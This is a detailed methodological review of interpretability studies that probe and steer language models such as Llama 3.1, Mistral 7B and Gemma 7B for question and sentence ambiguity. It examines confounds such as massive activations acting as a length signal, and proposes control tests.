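Zhang and colleagues studied three instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 and Gemma 7B IT. They ran each question through the model, took the residual-stream vectors at layer 14, and averaged them over all T tokens of the input:

h̄ = (1/T) Σ hₜ

They then trained a logistic probe on h̄, with 400 training questions and 1,000 test questions per class. Guessing would give 50%.

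They ranked the coordinates by the absolute value of their weights in the trained probe to find the ones that mattered most. They added Gaussian noise to the top k, measured how far the probe's accuracy fell, and chose one coordinate for Mistral, one for Gemma and three for Llama. They then trained a new probe on only those coordinates.

| Model | Selected coordinates | AmbigQA: all coordinates | AmbigQA: selected only | SituatedQA: all coordinates | SituatedQA: selected only |
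|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2070 | 93.30% | 90.30% | 94.14% | 92.35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 788, 1384, 4062 | 90.65% | 88.60% | 95.40% | 94.00% |
| Gemma 7B | 1995 | 95.25% | 92.00% | 97.10% | 96.90% |

The noise test is weaker evidence than it looks. Adding independent noise with standard deviation σ to a set S of coordinates changes the probe's weighted sum by a random amount with standard deviation

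σ √(Σ wᵢ²), with the sum running over the coordinates in S

For a given σ, the size of this disturbance depends only on the weights. The coordinates are also ranked by weight, so those at the top are bound to produce the largest disturbance. The test shows how heavily the probe depends on a few coordinates, but it shows nothing about the language model, because the noise goes in after the model has produced the vectors and no later layer receives it.

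Retraining the probe is more informative. A single coordinate separates ambiguous from clear questions nearly as well as the full vector does, and for Gemma on SituatedQA the difference is only 0.2 points. The same coordinates ranked highest in both datasets, although most of the next-ranked ones changed. In Mistral, the next four were 3240, 2043, 1909 and 1372 on AmbigQA and 2388, 2078, 53 and 2083 on SituatedQA. Probes that Zhang and colleagues trained on the selected coordinates in one dataset also worked well on the other.

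When they repeated the analysis at every layer, accuracy rose quickly and levelled off before layer 5 in all three models. In Gemma, the one-coordinate probe passed 90% at layer 2. They take this to mean that the model detects ambiguity early, before it starts to write an answer. Such early detection would be impressive, since noticing that a question about a president doesn't specify a country seems to require some understanding of the question.

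The models did far worse when asked about ambiguity directly. Zhang and colleagues compared the probes with four other methods. Three prompt the model either to judge whether a question is ambiguous or to choose between answering and asking for clarification. The fourth has the model rewrite the question more clearly and checks whether its uncertainty about the next token falls. These methods were between 47.1% and 62.1% accurate. This may mean that the models hold information about ambiguity that they fail to use in their replies. But the probe learned from 800 labelled questions from the same source, while the prompts contained a handful of examples at most, so the probe could also have learned to exploit a confound such as length.

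The selected-coordinate probes were also tested on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a dataset of mostly unambiguous factual questions, and classified 88.7–98.5% of them as clear. Because so few of the questions are ambiguous, a classifier that labeled every question clear would score even higher. The result therefore shows little more than that the probes do not often mislabel clear questions in this dataset as ambiguous.

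### Steering the model towards abstention

Zhang and colleagues steered the models to test whether the coordinates affect behaviour. They built the steering vector from 100 ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained, by refusing or asking for clarification, and 100 clear questions that it had answered. They centred the averaged activations of both groups and took the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, as the steering vector.

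They tested the steering vector on 500 ambiguous questions from each dataset, chosen because the unsteered model answered them directly, so the abstention rate before steering was 0%. They added either the whole vector or only its entries at selected coordinates. For the reverse test, they took 500 ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained and subtracted the vector at the selected coordinates.

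| Model and dataset | Abstains: selected coordinates | Abstains: top 50 | Abstains: top 100 | Abstains: whole vector | Reverse test: answers directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AmbigQA | 52.0% | 54.6% | 58.2% | 62.8% | 56.2% |
| Llama, SituatedQA | 50.4% | 62.6% | 74.0% | 93.2% | 52.6% |
| Mistral, AmbigQA | 18.0% | 27.4% | 38.4% | 68.8% | 20.2% |
| Mistral, SituatedQA | 23.8% | 32.8% | 35.4% | 73.6% | 22.6% |
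| Gemma, AmbigQA | 13.2% | 20.0% | 28.8% | 53.6% | 18.4% |
| Gemma, SituatedQA | 11.6% | 16.0% | 17.6% | 56.8% | 16.6% |

In Llama, three of the 4,096 coordinates produce 83% of the whole vector's effect on AmbigQA and 54% on SituatedQA. In Mistral and Gemma, the single selected coordinate produces between a fifth and a third of the effect. The effect also carries over between datasets. A vector from AmbigQA, restricted to Llama's three coordinates, made the model abstain on 50% of the SituatedQA questions.

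Zhang and colleagues emphasise the gain per coordinate, which is 17.3 percentage points for Llama's three coordinates on AmbigQA and about 0.015 for the whole vector. Dividing by the number of coordinates is misleading if the vector's entries differ greatly in size, because a few large entries can account for most of its length. A fairer comparison would use other small sets of coordinates and changes of equal length, but Zhang and colleagues report no such control.

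The reverse test is evidence that the direction of steering matters and that the selected coordinates have some influence on whether these models answer. When Zhang and colleagues applied the original steering to questions on which the model already abstained, at least 92.6% of the abstentions remained in every model and dataset. Reversing the sign turned 16.6–56.2% of abstentions into direct answers. This difference makes it unlikely that steering simply scrambles the model's behaviour. Scrambling could turn answers into abstentions in one test and abstentions into answers in the other, since each can only change towards the other, but it would not readily explain why the effect on abstentions depends on the sign.

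### Whether the vector carries ambiguity or abstention

This influence might have little to do with ambiguity. The two groups used to compute the steering vector differ both in whether the questions were ambiguous and in whether the model abstained or answered. A direction that encoded only that the model was about to abstain would separate the groups just as well, and adding it would make the model abstain. Zhang and colleagues also appended a suffix to each input to reinforce the desired style of response. If the suffix differed between the groups, as its purpose suggests, the vector may also reflect that difference.

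Comparing other pairs of groups would separate ambiguity from abstention. Comparing ambiguous questions that the model declined with ambiguous questions that it answered would give a direction for abstention, with ambiguity held roughly constant. Comparing ambiguous and clear questions that the model answered would give a direction for ambiguity, with behaviour held constant. If adding this second direction made the model ask for the missing detail, that would be much better evidence that a representation of ambiguity influences the response.

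Testing the steering on clear questions would also help. If steering makes a model decline "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" as often as it declines the version without a country, it induces caution in general. Zhang and colleagues intend their steering only for questions that the probe has already classified as ambiguous. They therefore checked for harm to clear questions by running the probe on TriviaQA, and did not measure how steering affects those questions.

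Abstention is also an imperfect measure of whether a model has noticed an ambiguity. GPT-4.1 judged the responses under instructions to accept any reply that asked for clarification, pointed out that the question was vague, or declined for lack of information. In one of the acceptable examples in the instructions, the model responds to a question about the NBA finals by saying that it has no real-time information and suggesting that the user check the news. A model could give that reply because of its knowledge cut-off, without noticing that the question leaves out the year.

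Most published examples of steered responses are of this kind. Before steering, Gemma answered "Who is the current prime minister of iraq?" with a name. Afterwards, it replied that it had no access to real-time information. When asked which YouTube video has the most views, Llama named "Baby Shark Dance" before steering and replied afterwards that it could not search for a specific video. Mistral's steered reply to a question about men's world cups comes closest to recognising the ambiguity. It states that the answer depends on the context, but the printed part doesn't mention that several sports have a world cup.

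The measure can also miss responses that handle ambiguity well without abstaining. For example, a model might give the most valuable player from each of two All-Star games, and the judge's categories have no obvious place for such a reply. A stricter measure would count only responses that name the missing detail or set out the alternatives.

### Coordinates with huge values

The index numbers of the selected coordinates suggest another explanation for the probe results. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a very few residual-stream values are enormous. They count a value as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median of the values around it. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values for a short input qualified. The largest was above 2,000, and the median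 was about 0.2.

Massive activations occur in a few fixed coordinates and at a few tokens. In every language model that Sun and colleagues describe, these tokens include the first one. In some models, such as Mistral 7B, they also include punctuation and words with little meaning of their own, like "and" and "of". The activations emerge in the early layers and hardly change until the last few.

Massive activations also hardly change from one text to another. Across 100 texts, the largest value in the Llama 2 model averaged 2,556.8, with a standard deviation of 141.0. When Sun and colleagues set the massive values to zero in a single layer, the model could no longer predict text. When they replaced each value with its average, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, stayed at 5.47 on their first test corpus. The values evidently have to be large for the model to work, but they don't record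 anything about the particular text. Sun and colleagues conclude that they act as fixed biases, partly by drawing the attention of later tokens to the token that carries them. More recently, *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* has also linked massive activations to nearly constant hidden representations.

Sun and colleagues number the coordinates of the same vector that Zhang and colleagues probed, so we can compare their coordinate numbers directly. The massive activations of Mistral 7B are in coordinate 2070, which Zhang and colleagues selected for Mistral. The vector has 4,096 coordinates, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

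However, Sun and colleagues examined version 0.1 of Mistral 7B and an instruction-tuned version 0.2, whereas Zhang and colleagues used an instruction-tuned version 0.3 for their ambiguity probe. Sun and colleagues found that instruction tuning left the positions of massive activations largely unchanged. They also found 2070 in Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model from the same company, and suggest that its developers may have started from Mistral 7B. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, confirm that version 0.3 has massive activations. Setting them to zero raised the model's perplexity from 4.99 to about 26 million, while setting them to their average left it at 4.99. Coordinate 2070 is therefore very likely still massive in the model that Zhang and colleagues used.

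The evidence is less complete for the other two models. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) found in *House of Cards* that massive activations in Llama 3 8B start in layer 2 and always occupy the same coordinates, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a later version. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma 7B when the input began with the usual start-of-text marker.

| Probed model | Selected coordinates | Evidence on massive activations in related versions | Same coordinates? |
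|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 2070 | Sun and colleagues locate them in 2070 in v0.1 | Very likely |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 788, 1384, 4062 | Oh and colleagues find them in a few fixed coordinates of Llama 3 8B | Not established |
| Gemma 7B IT | 1995 | Owen and colleagues find them in Gemma 7B | Not established |

The weights of all three models are public, so anyone can determine the entries in the last column by running each model on one question and listing the largest values at the first token.

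### How averaging turns a constant into a measure of length

A value that is the same for every question can't distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones. But the probe reads an average over all tokens, and the average depends on how many there are. Suppose that some coordinate has the value M at the first token and an average of m at the others. Its average over T tokens is

m + (M − m)/T

If M is huge and m is close to zero, the average is almost exactly M/T. In an invented example where the value is 300 at the first token and about 0 everywhere else, the average is 25 for a 12-token question and 16.7 for an 18-token one. A probe that uses only this coordinate, with its cut-off halfway between these averages at 20.8, would classify questions purely by length, labelling those of up to 14 tokens ambiguous and all longer ones clear.

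The argument is stronger when the tokeniser puts a start-of-text marker before the question, as many do. Later tokens cannot affect the marker's vector, so the vector is the same for every question, and its contribution to h̄ varies only with T.

Even if ambiguity did change the coordinate at the other tokens, differences in question length could hide the effect. In the example, adding a 13th token lowers the average from 25 to 23.1. To have as large an effect, ambiguity would have to change the coordinate by about 2 at each of the other 11 tokens, where typical values are well below 1.

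In the examples that Zhang and colleagues print, the clear questions are longer than the ambiguous ones because the annotators clarified them by adding details. The All-Star question grows from eight words to ten, and the president question from six to eight. Zhang and colleagues don't report the average length of each class or the accuracy of a probe that uses only question length.

The length explanation is an inference from combining these papers, and none of them tests it, but it accounts for several of the findings. A length detector would work on both datasets if their questions are similar in length, and it would use the same coordinates each time because the massive coordinates are fixed. It would also classify most TriviaQA questions as clear if they tend to be longer than the ambiguous questions in the training set.

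The early levelling-off fits too, since massive activations appear at layer 2 in Mistral 7B, according to Sun and colleagues, and at the same layer in Llama 3 8B. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that Gemma 7B is unusual because all its token vectors start out very long, and the model then shrinks all but the first. A gap in length between the first token and the rest could therefore form without the sudden growth seen in other models, but this doesn't show that coordinate 1995 is responsible.

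Zhang and colleagues also found that average activation differs much more between the two classes on the selected coordinates than on the other high-ranking ones, and they offer this as evidence that the selected coordinates are special. The length explanation also predicts this, because in the example the class averages differ by 8.3, which is impossible for a coordinate whose values are all below 1. Dividing each difference by the coordinate's own spread would make the comparison fairer.

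The ranking by weight may favour massive coordinates for a similar reason. Many implementations of logistic regression add a penalty of (λ/2) Σ wⱼ² to the training loss. The best weights then satisfy

wⱼ = (1/λ) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) h̄ᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over the training questions, yᵢ is the label of question i, pᵢ is the probe's prediction and h̄ᵢⱼ is the value of coordinate j. If one coordinate is a copy of another at ten times the scale, it gets ten times the weight, although the two contain the same information. Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether they used such a penalty or rescaled the coordinates first.

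### Evidence against the length explanation

Length alone may not explain accuracy this high. A probe classifies questions one at a time, so length would have to separate clear questions from ambiguous ones across the whole dataset, not just within each pair. "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" and "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" both have eight words, so no cut-off on word count can classify both correctly. If lengths in each class are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the class averages differ by d, the best cut-off has an accuracy of Φ(d/(2s)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 90% requires d to be about 2.6s, and Gemma's 96.9% on SituatedQA requires about 3.7s. If s is 2 tokens, the rewrites would have to average about 5 tokens longer for 90% and 7 or 8 longer for 96.9%. The printed rewrites add only two words each, though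 two examples are too few to estimate an average.

How the input begins also affects whether massive activations occur at the first token. Oh and colleagues found that Mistral 7B has them at the start-of-text marker if there is one, and otherwise at the first full stop, with none at the first word. But Sun and colleagues, who left the marker out in their main experiments, list the first token as one of their locations in this model. If Zhang and colleagues also left the marker out, the average at coordinate 2070 might depend on how many tokens such as "of" the question contains, rather than on its length or ambiguity.

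The steering results need a separate explanation, because the model never computes the average h̄. A coordinate that measures question length in h̄ therefore doesn't give the model that information. Steering changes the coordinate at the tokens themselves, and changing a massive coordinate there could have wide effects whatever it represents. Llama 2 and Mistral divide every entry of a vector by the root mean square of all its entries before each layer processes it. If 4,096 entries all have magnitude 0.3, their root mean square is also 0.3. Raising one entry to 50 increases the root mean square to 0.84, so the layer receives every other entry at about a third of its former size.

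This mechanism can't explain everything either. A coordinate of −50 would shrink the others as much as one of +50, but reversing the steering vector clearly changed its effect, so the coordinates must do something that depends on their sign. In Mistral, most of the steering effect comes from the other coordinates. Massive values would tend to dominate a first principal component because their averages vary so much with length. If they had dominated this one completely, leaving out the other coordinates should have made little difference, so the steering vector probably contains more than length.

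### Tests that would decide between them

The easiest test is to train a probe on the number of tokens alone, using the same training and test questions. If it reaches about 90%, the high scores of the one-coordinate probes are no evidence that the model encodes missing detail. If it reaches only 65%, length can't account for those scores. Another test, nearly as easy, is to plot the averaged coordinate against 1/T within each class. If the length explanation is right, the ambiguous and clear questions should lie on the same straight line.

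A more decisive test would use questions matched for length and leave the first token, the start-of-text marker, out of the average. The marker's vector is the same for every question, so omitting it can't remove any information about ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues already have 2,000 test questions per dataset, so researchers could select ambiguous and clear questions with equal numbers of tokens, as with the two eight-word questions above, or write new ones. For example, "Who was the president back then in 1989?" has as many words as the version that mentions Russia but still lacks a country. It would also help to include some underspecified questions that are longer than the clear ones, because the two explanations predict opposite results for them.

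| Test of a one-coordinate probe | If the coordinate tracks length | If it tracks missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of tokens | accuracy near 50% | accuracy stays high |
| Equal numbers of tokens, first token left out of the average | accuracy near 50% | accuracy stays high |
| Original probe on long underspecified and short clear questions | accuracy below 50% | accuracy stays high |

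A coordinate could pass all of these tests and still respond to something other than missing detail. Annotators wrote the clear versions of the AmbigQA questions but not the originals, so the two versions may differ in other ways. In the All-Star example, the rewrite adds the missing detail, "NBA", but also corrects the grammar by changing "game 2018" to "game in 2018". To rule out that the coordinate responds to such corrections, annotators would have to correct the grammar of the ambiguous questions too, without adding the missing detail.

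## Probing variants of one ambiguous sentence

Swapping one word at a time mostly avoids the length problem, because "The man saw the woman with the telescope" and "The man saw the woman with the dress" have the same number of words. Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *Trick or Neat*, built a dataset of such variants and asked four models whether each sentence was ambiguous. Probes trained on the models' activations were right much more often than the models' answers. However, a sentence's label depends on how its words were chosen, so a probe could do well by recognising kinds of words.

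### From 40 sentences to 1,529

The AmbAdv dataset starts from 8 syntactically ambiguous sentences, such as "I saw a dog in my pyjamas", and 16 lexically ambiguous ones, such as "Give me a ring". Another 16 items are phonological pairs that sound alike, such as "It's not easy to wreck a nice beach" and "It's not easy to recognize speech". Karamolegkou and colleagues then changed the sentences in four ways.

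| Change | Sentences in the dataset | Variant of the telescope sentence | Its label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | The man saw the woman with the telescope. | ambiguous |
| Word order | 24 | The woman saw the man with the telescope. | ambiguous |
| Synonym | 668 | The man saw the woman with the binoculars. | ambiguous |
| Random word | 532 | The man saw the woman with the book. | clear |
| Rhyming word | 265 | The man saw the woman with the gyroscope. | clear |

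"Synonym" is a loose term here, since it covers replacing "man" with "nurse" and "telescope" with "phone". Of the 1,529 sentences, 1,097 belong to the syntactic set and 671 are labeled "ambiguous".

Each of the five sentences in the table has two grammatical readings. Karamolegkou and colleagues label the sentence about the book clear because nobody uses a book to see. Their labels therefore depend more on how uncertain a reader would be about the meaning than on whether the grammar allows two readings. People seem to share these judgements, since three annotators labelled half of the dataset and agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91.

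### What the models answered

The four models have 7 to 8 billion parameters each. Two of the eight prompts asked whether the sentence was ambiguous or had more than one interpretation, given knowledge of the world. The other six varied the answer words, for instance using "True or False". For the phonological pairs, the prompts asked about both sentences together. The table gives average accuracy over the eight prompts and includes the entailment benchmark AmbiEnt for comparison.

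| Model | Syntactic | Lexical | Phonological | AmbiEnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.436 | 0.491 | 0.781 | 0.693 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.360 | 0.407 | 0.647 | 0.703 |
| Llama 3 | 0.462 | 0.360 | 0.697 | 0.636 |
| Gemma | 0.525 | 0.268 | 0.247 | 0.299 |

Gemma has the best score on the syntactic set only because it answered "yes" to almost every sentence and about 53% of them are ambiguous. Answering this way gave it 0.268 on the lexical set and 0.299 on AmbiEnt, where most sentences are unambiguous. Always answering "no" would have scored about 0.73 on each of those two sets, higher than any of the models scored.

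Karamolegkou and colleagues conclude that most of the models are biased towards "yes", but this bias can't explain the syntactic results. If a model's answers were unrelated to the labels, its accuracy would be between 0.47 and 0.53, however often it answered "yes". Mistral's 0.360 is far below that range. The published error rates for each kind of change show why. They imply roughly the following shares of "ambiguous" answers in the syntactic set, assuming the models always gave a valid answer and the labels follow the rule in the first table.

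| Model | Synonym (ambiguous) | Random word (clear) | Rhyming word (clear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 39% | 50% | 57% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 56% | 82% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 74% | 79% | 87% |
| Gemma | 98% | 92% | 92% |

Three of the four models labeled the clear sentences as ambiguous more often than the ambiguous ones. A likely reason is that many of the clear sentences are strange, which encourages reinterpretation. When the models were prompted for two readings of "The mug saw the woman with the telescope", Qwen's answer noted that Mug could be somebody's name, and Llama's included a metaphorical reading.

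The models' explanations also show signs of memorisation. When asked about "The guy saw the girl with the telescope", Qwen gave readings about a man and a woman, as in the original sentence. Karamolegkou and colleagues suspect that the original was in the models' training data, since many of the study's source sentences are online.

### What the probes found

For the probing experiment, Karamolegkou and colleagues used only 142 sentences, all variants of the telescope sentence. They recorded the residual stream at several tokens and trained a separate logistic probe for each token role and layer. They used five-fold cross-validation, training each probe on four fifths of the sentences and testing it on the rest, so that every sentence was tested once. They report results for Llama and Gemma.

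| Token | Probe accuracy | Where in the network |
|---|---|---|
| First noun, verb | 0.6–0.7 | flat from the middle layers |
| Last noun, final punctuation | 0.9 or higher | from about layer 5 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.85–0.90 | from layer 12 |

The threshold at layer 5 is approximate, because their appendix gives 0.83 for Llama's last noun at layer 6. The model starts its answer from the last token of the prompt, which comes after the sentence and the formatting instructions. Attention has to bring information about the sentence to that token, so it is unsurprising that the probe succeeds there only in later layers.

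They also plotted the activations along their first two principal components. They found that the ambiguous and clear sentences formed clusters, but found no clear direction that coded uniquely for ambiguity. Such a direction could still exist, since the plots show only the two directions along which the activations vary most. The weight vector of a highly accurate linear probe also defines a direction, but it is uncertain whether that direction tracks ambiguity or something else that differs between the two groups.

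### What a probe could learn from the words

A probe at the last noun might simply detect optical instruments, which include "telescope" and "binoculars" but not "dress" or "book". This would not separate many of the sentences, because the random and rhyming replacements often change the subject or the object and leave "telescope" in place. The labels in the plots identify 129 of the 142 sentences. By the labelling rule, 66 of these are ambiguous and 63 are clear, and "telescope" is the last word of 44 ambiguous sentences and 40 clear ones. Even if every other final noun perfectly predicts its sentence's label, a probe using only the last word could classify at most 89 of the 129 correctly, or 69%.

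The probe at the last noun must therefore use information that attention has carried there from earlier words. The results by layer support this, since the probes could not decode the label at the first layer, before the model has mixed in any context.

A probe could still predict the label from earlier words, even if the model doesn't represent ambiguity. All 66 ambiguous sentences have a person as subject, a person as object and something to look through (counting phones and cameras) at the end. Every clear sentence lacks at least one of these properties. A probe could give one point for each property and label a sentence ambiguous if it scores three. A linear probe can compute this sum if the model encodes the three properties along suitable directions.

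| Information available | Most sentences that a rule could get right |
|---|---|
| Final noun | 89 of 129 (69%) |
| Subject | 92 of 129 (71%) |
| Whether the subject and object are both people | 114 of 129 (88%) |
| Both people, and something to look through at the end | 129 of 129 (100%) |

These figures are upper limits on known sentences, but the probes had to classify new ones. A probe could still generalise from "nurse" to "detective", or from "mug" to "vase", if the model represents the two words as similar. Some replacements are even easier to detect because they aren't nouns, as in "The man saw the hello with the telescope".

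The subject of the sentence explains the probes' moderate success at the first noun and the verb, where a left-to-right model can't yet know how the sentence will end. "The mug" reveals the label because every sentence with an out-of-place subject is unambiguous. But 58 of the 129 sentences begin with "The man saw", and exactly half of them are ambiguous. The prompt templates put the question before the sentence and the formatting instructions after it, so under a single template, the activations at "man" and "saw" are identical in all 58, and no probe can beat 50% on them. The best possible rule based on the subject reaches 71%, just above the observed 0.6–0.7. Unequal class sizes don't explain the probes' success, because the classes are almost equal.

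The shared opening also explains one pattern in the plots. Karamolegkou and colleagues observed that ambiguous and clear variants cluster around the original sentence, most visibly at the verb, and suggested memorisation as a possible cause. But at the verb, the original and every other sentence that begins with "The man saw" must fall on exactly the same point, even in a model that was never trained on the original.

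### Unused knowledge or a different lesson

Karamolegkou and colleagues infer that the models contain relevant information that they don't use when answering, but the comparison behind this inference is uneven. The answers cover 1,097 sentences built from eight originals, while the probes cover variants of one original. The probes were also trained on more than a hundred labelled examples, whereas the models were given no examples showing that "with the book" should count as clear.

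A model may have knowledge about ambiguity that its answers don't show. To answer correctly, it has to interpret the question, apply the intended definition of ambiguity and put its answer in the required format, and it can fail at any of these steps. Karamolegkou and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompting revealed less of models' linguistic knowledge than measuring the probabilities they gave to sentences. The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy in some cases. Mistral's accuracy on the phonological pairs ranged from 0.177 to 0.819 across the eight prompts.

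The alternative is that the probe learned to detect out-of-place words, or people and viewing devices, because those features are enough to predict the label in these sentences. The models' answers may even depend on the same signal. If a model answers "ambiguous" when a sentence is strange, while the probe learns that strange sentences are labeled "clear", the probe will be right when the model is wrong, even if the model has no knowledge that it fails to use. The evidence for this is weaker in the models with published probes than in Mistral. Llama called strange sentences ambiguous only somewhat more often than the others, and Gemma gave the same answer to nearly everything.

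A control task with random labels wouldn't reveal confounds. Comparing Gemma's probability of "yes" for ambiguous and clear sentences would be more useful than counting its answers. If the probability were 0.99 for ambiguous sentences and 0.90 for clear ones, information about ambiguity would have reached the output, and only the cut-off for answering "yes" would be wrong.

### Sentences that would separate the explanations

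Better sentences would make the label depend on how the words fit together. In this invented set, all four sentences are the same length, each mentions two people, and none has an out-of-place word.

| | "…with the telescope" | "…with the pencil" |
|---|---|---|
| "The man saw the woman…" | ambiguous | clear |
| "The man drew the woman…" | clear | ambiguous |

A probe that detects viewing devices would get two of the four right. A probe that adds one score for the verb to another for the noun cannot get all four right, because the scores of the two ambiguous sentences add up to the same total as the scores of the two clear ones. The best test would apply the original probe without retraining it. If the probe classified new sets of this kind correctly, the activations would have to contain information about whether the noun suits the verb as an instrument.

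That would still be only part of what makes the sentence ambiguous, since the woman must also be a plausible owner of the object. Context can vary both while the final sentence stays the same. Arnold and Gröbner (2025), in *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models*, used context in a related way. They wrote 100 prompts. One gives a carpenter a saw and a beam a notch, then breaks off after "The carpenter cuts the beam with a", so that the next word could name either the instrument or a feature of the beam. To test a probe for ambiguity, researchers could put these contexts before "The man saw the woman with the telescope":

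- "The man and the woman have telescopes. The boy has an umbrella." Both readings remain possible.
- "The man and the boy have telescopes. The woman has an umbrella." The man probably looked through it.
- "The woman and the boy have telescopes. The man has an umbrella." The woman probably had it.

All three contexts contain the same words, so a probe cannot infer the label from vocabulary or length. If the probe still succeeded, that would be good evidence that the model tracks which readings the context supports, but not that it has a separate signal for ambiguity.

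Karamolegkou and colleagues did not change the model's activations, so their results can't show whether the model uses the information. Arnold and Gröbner did change activations, in a Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters. The model originally completed their prompts with the instrument in 75% of cases, the feature in 4% and some other word in 21%. They then multiplied the value vector of one attention head in the first layer by negative numbers, which reverses the head's contribution. Instruments fell to 33% and features rose to 36%, while nearly a third of the completions were neither. The head therefore affects which reading the model produces, but this doesn't show that the model can detect two readings in a finished sentence.

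A similar intervention could test the probe's direction. Researchers could take the activation at the last token of the prompt for an ambiguous sentence and move it along that direction until the probe classifies it as clear. If this lowered the probability of "yes", and moving the activation equally far in random directions did not, the model would be using the signal as expected. If the probability rose, the model would be treating the signal more like strangeness. If the probability didn't change, the model might have knowledge it doesn't use, or the probe's direction might be unrelated to how the model answers.

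## Separate directions for lexical, syntactic, scopal and pragmatic ambiguity

Nikas and colleagues computed a direction for each of four kinds of ambiguity, moved the models' activations along it, and measured whether the models became more or less likely to call a sentence ambiguous. They reported that the effect was selective but weak. They then fine-tuned the models while discouraging changes outside the span of the four directions. This greatly improved the match between confidence and accuracy, but random directions produced most of the improvement too.

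### The pairs of sentences

The sentences come from AmbiEnt, a dataset of premise-hypothesis pairs. Liu and colleagues wrote or selected 142 of the pairs. For the other 1,503, a language model generated candidates, two linguistics students annotated each one, and members of the team reconciled the annotations. About 35% of the pairs are ambiguous, and each of these has a rewrite for every reading.

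Ordinary readers recognise the different readings of ambiguous sentences. When nine crowdworkers judged how the premise of each ambiguous example related to its hypothesis, they hardly agreed (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.67 when an unambiguous rewrite replaced the ambiguous sentence.

Nikas and colleagues paired each ambiguous sentence with each of its rewrites, so a sentence with two readings appears in two pairs. They kept the four kinds of ambiguity that had enough examples.

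| Kind | Ambiguous sentence | Clear rewrites (words added) | Training pairs | Validation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car. | I'm worried the cat was hit by a car. (0) I'm sorry to share that the cat was hit by a car. (3) | 497 | 124 |
| Lexical | John and Anna are married. | John and Anna are both married. (1) John and Anna are married to each other. (3) | 244 | 61 |
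| Scopal | The novel has not been banned in many schools. | There are many schools where the novel has not been banned. (2) It is not the case that the novel has been banned in many schools. (5) | 90 | 22 |
| Syntactic | There will be more interesting seminars. | There will be more seminars that are interesting. (2) There will be seminars that are more interesting. (2) | 76 | 19 |

In the pragmatic example, "I'm afraid" either expresses a fear or politely introduces bad news. The cat may be fine on the first reading, but on the second a car did hit it. Liu and colleagues count an ambiguity as pragmatic when a literal and a pragmatic interpretation are both available.

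The meaning of the scopal example depends on whether "not" applies to "many" or the other way round. On the surface-scope reading, the words apply in order, so the sentence denies that many schools have banned the novel. On the inverse-scope reading, many schools have not banned it, though many others may have. Fang, Li and Cong, in *Understanding Quantifier Scope with Large Language Models*, found that most of the models they tested preferred surface scope. *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025) reports the same preference in English speakers. A model that strongly prefers surface scope may process the ambiguous sentence almost as if it were the surface-scope rewrite, which would leave little interpretive uncertainty to detect.

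The boundaries between the four sets are blurred. The first example could be called lexical, since "afraid" arguably has two senses. The second is labelled lexical, but it closely resembles another AmbiEnt sentence, "Jenny and Zoe solved the puzzle", which Li and colleagues put in a separate class for sentences that leave unclear whether people acted together or individually. Liu and colleagues assigned kinds to a random sample of only 100 ambiguous examples, so most of the labels behind the 1,133 pairs must have another source. Still, pragmatic pairs make up 55% of the four sets, which matches their share of these four kinds in the original sample.

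### How models treat the sentences without steering

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2023 or earlier on the ambiguous sentences, and the models did badly when asked about ambiguity directly. GPT-4 gave contradictory answers for 76% of the pairs of readings, affirming that the sentence might have either reading, that it could only have the first, and that it could only have the second.

Another test used the models' predictions instead of their answers. For each rewrite d of an ambiguous sentence a, Liu and colleagues sampled 100 continuations c and measured how much less probable they were after the ambiguous sentence:

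D = average of [log P(c | d) − log P(c | a)]

A model that weighs the readings properly should keep D small. If P(c | a) is a weighted sum over the readings, it is at least p(d) × P(c | d), where p(d) is the weight of the reading that the rewrite expresses. D therefore cannot exceed −log p(d), which is 0.69 when that weight is one half.

Liu and colleagues compared D for the true readings with D for a distractor, rather than using this limit. The distractor was a copy of the ambiguous sentence with one noun changed, for instance from "school" to "library". A model passed on a sentence if the continuations of every true reading fitted the ambiguous sentence better than the distractor's continuations did. The four models they could test this way passed on 69–81% of sentences, compared with 32.8% for random guessing.

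This suggests that the predictions allow for each reading to some degree, even in models that answer questions about ambiguity inconsistently. But a new noun often changes the topic, which makes it easy for the actual readings to score better than the distractor. Liu and colleagues also noticed that the rewrites were often more stilted and formal than the originals. That difference affects any direction computed from the same pairs.

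### From pairs to directions

Nikas and colleagues put each sentence into a prompt that defines ambiguity, gives eight example sentences labelled "Yes" or "No", and asks for the same judgement on the new sentence. They recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the first token after the final "Answer:". For each kind of ambiguity and each layer, the direction is the difference between the mean activation for the ambiguous sentences and the mean activation for their rewrites.

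Using both rewrites has a useful consequence. If readings A and B have the vectors h_A and h_B, the two pairs together contribute the average difference

h_ambiguous − (h_A + h_B)/2

which is the distance and direction from the midpoint of the readings to the ambiguous sentence. If the model represented every ambiguous sentence as an even blend of its readings, the result would be zero. The method therefore looks for something that ambiguous sentences share beyond a blend, such as a signal that more than one reading exists, or full activity for both readings at once.

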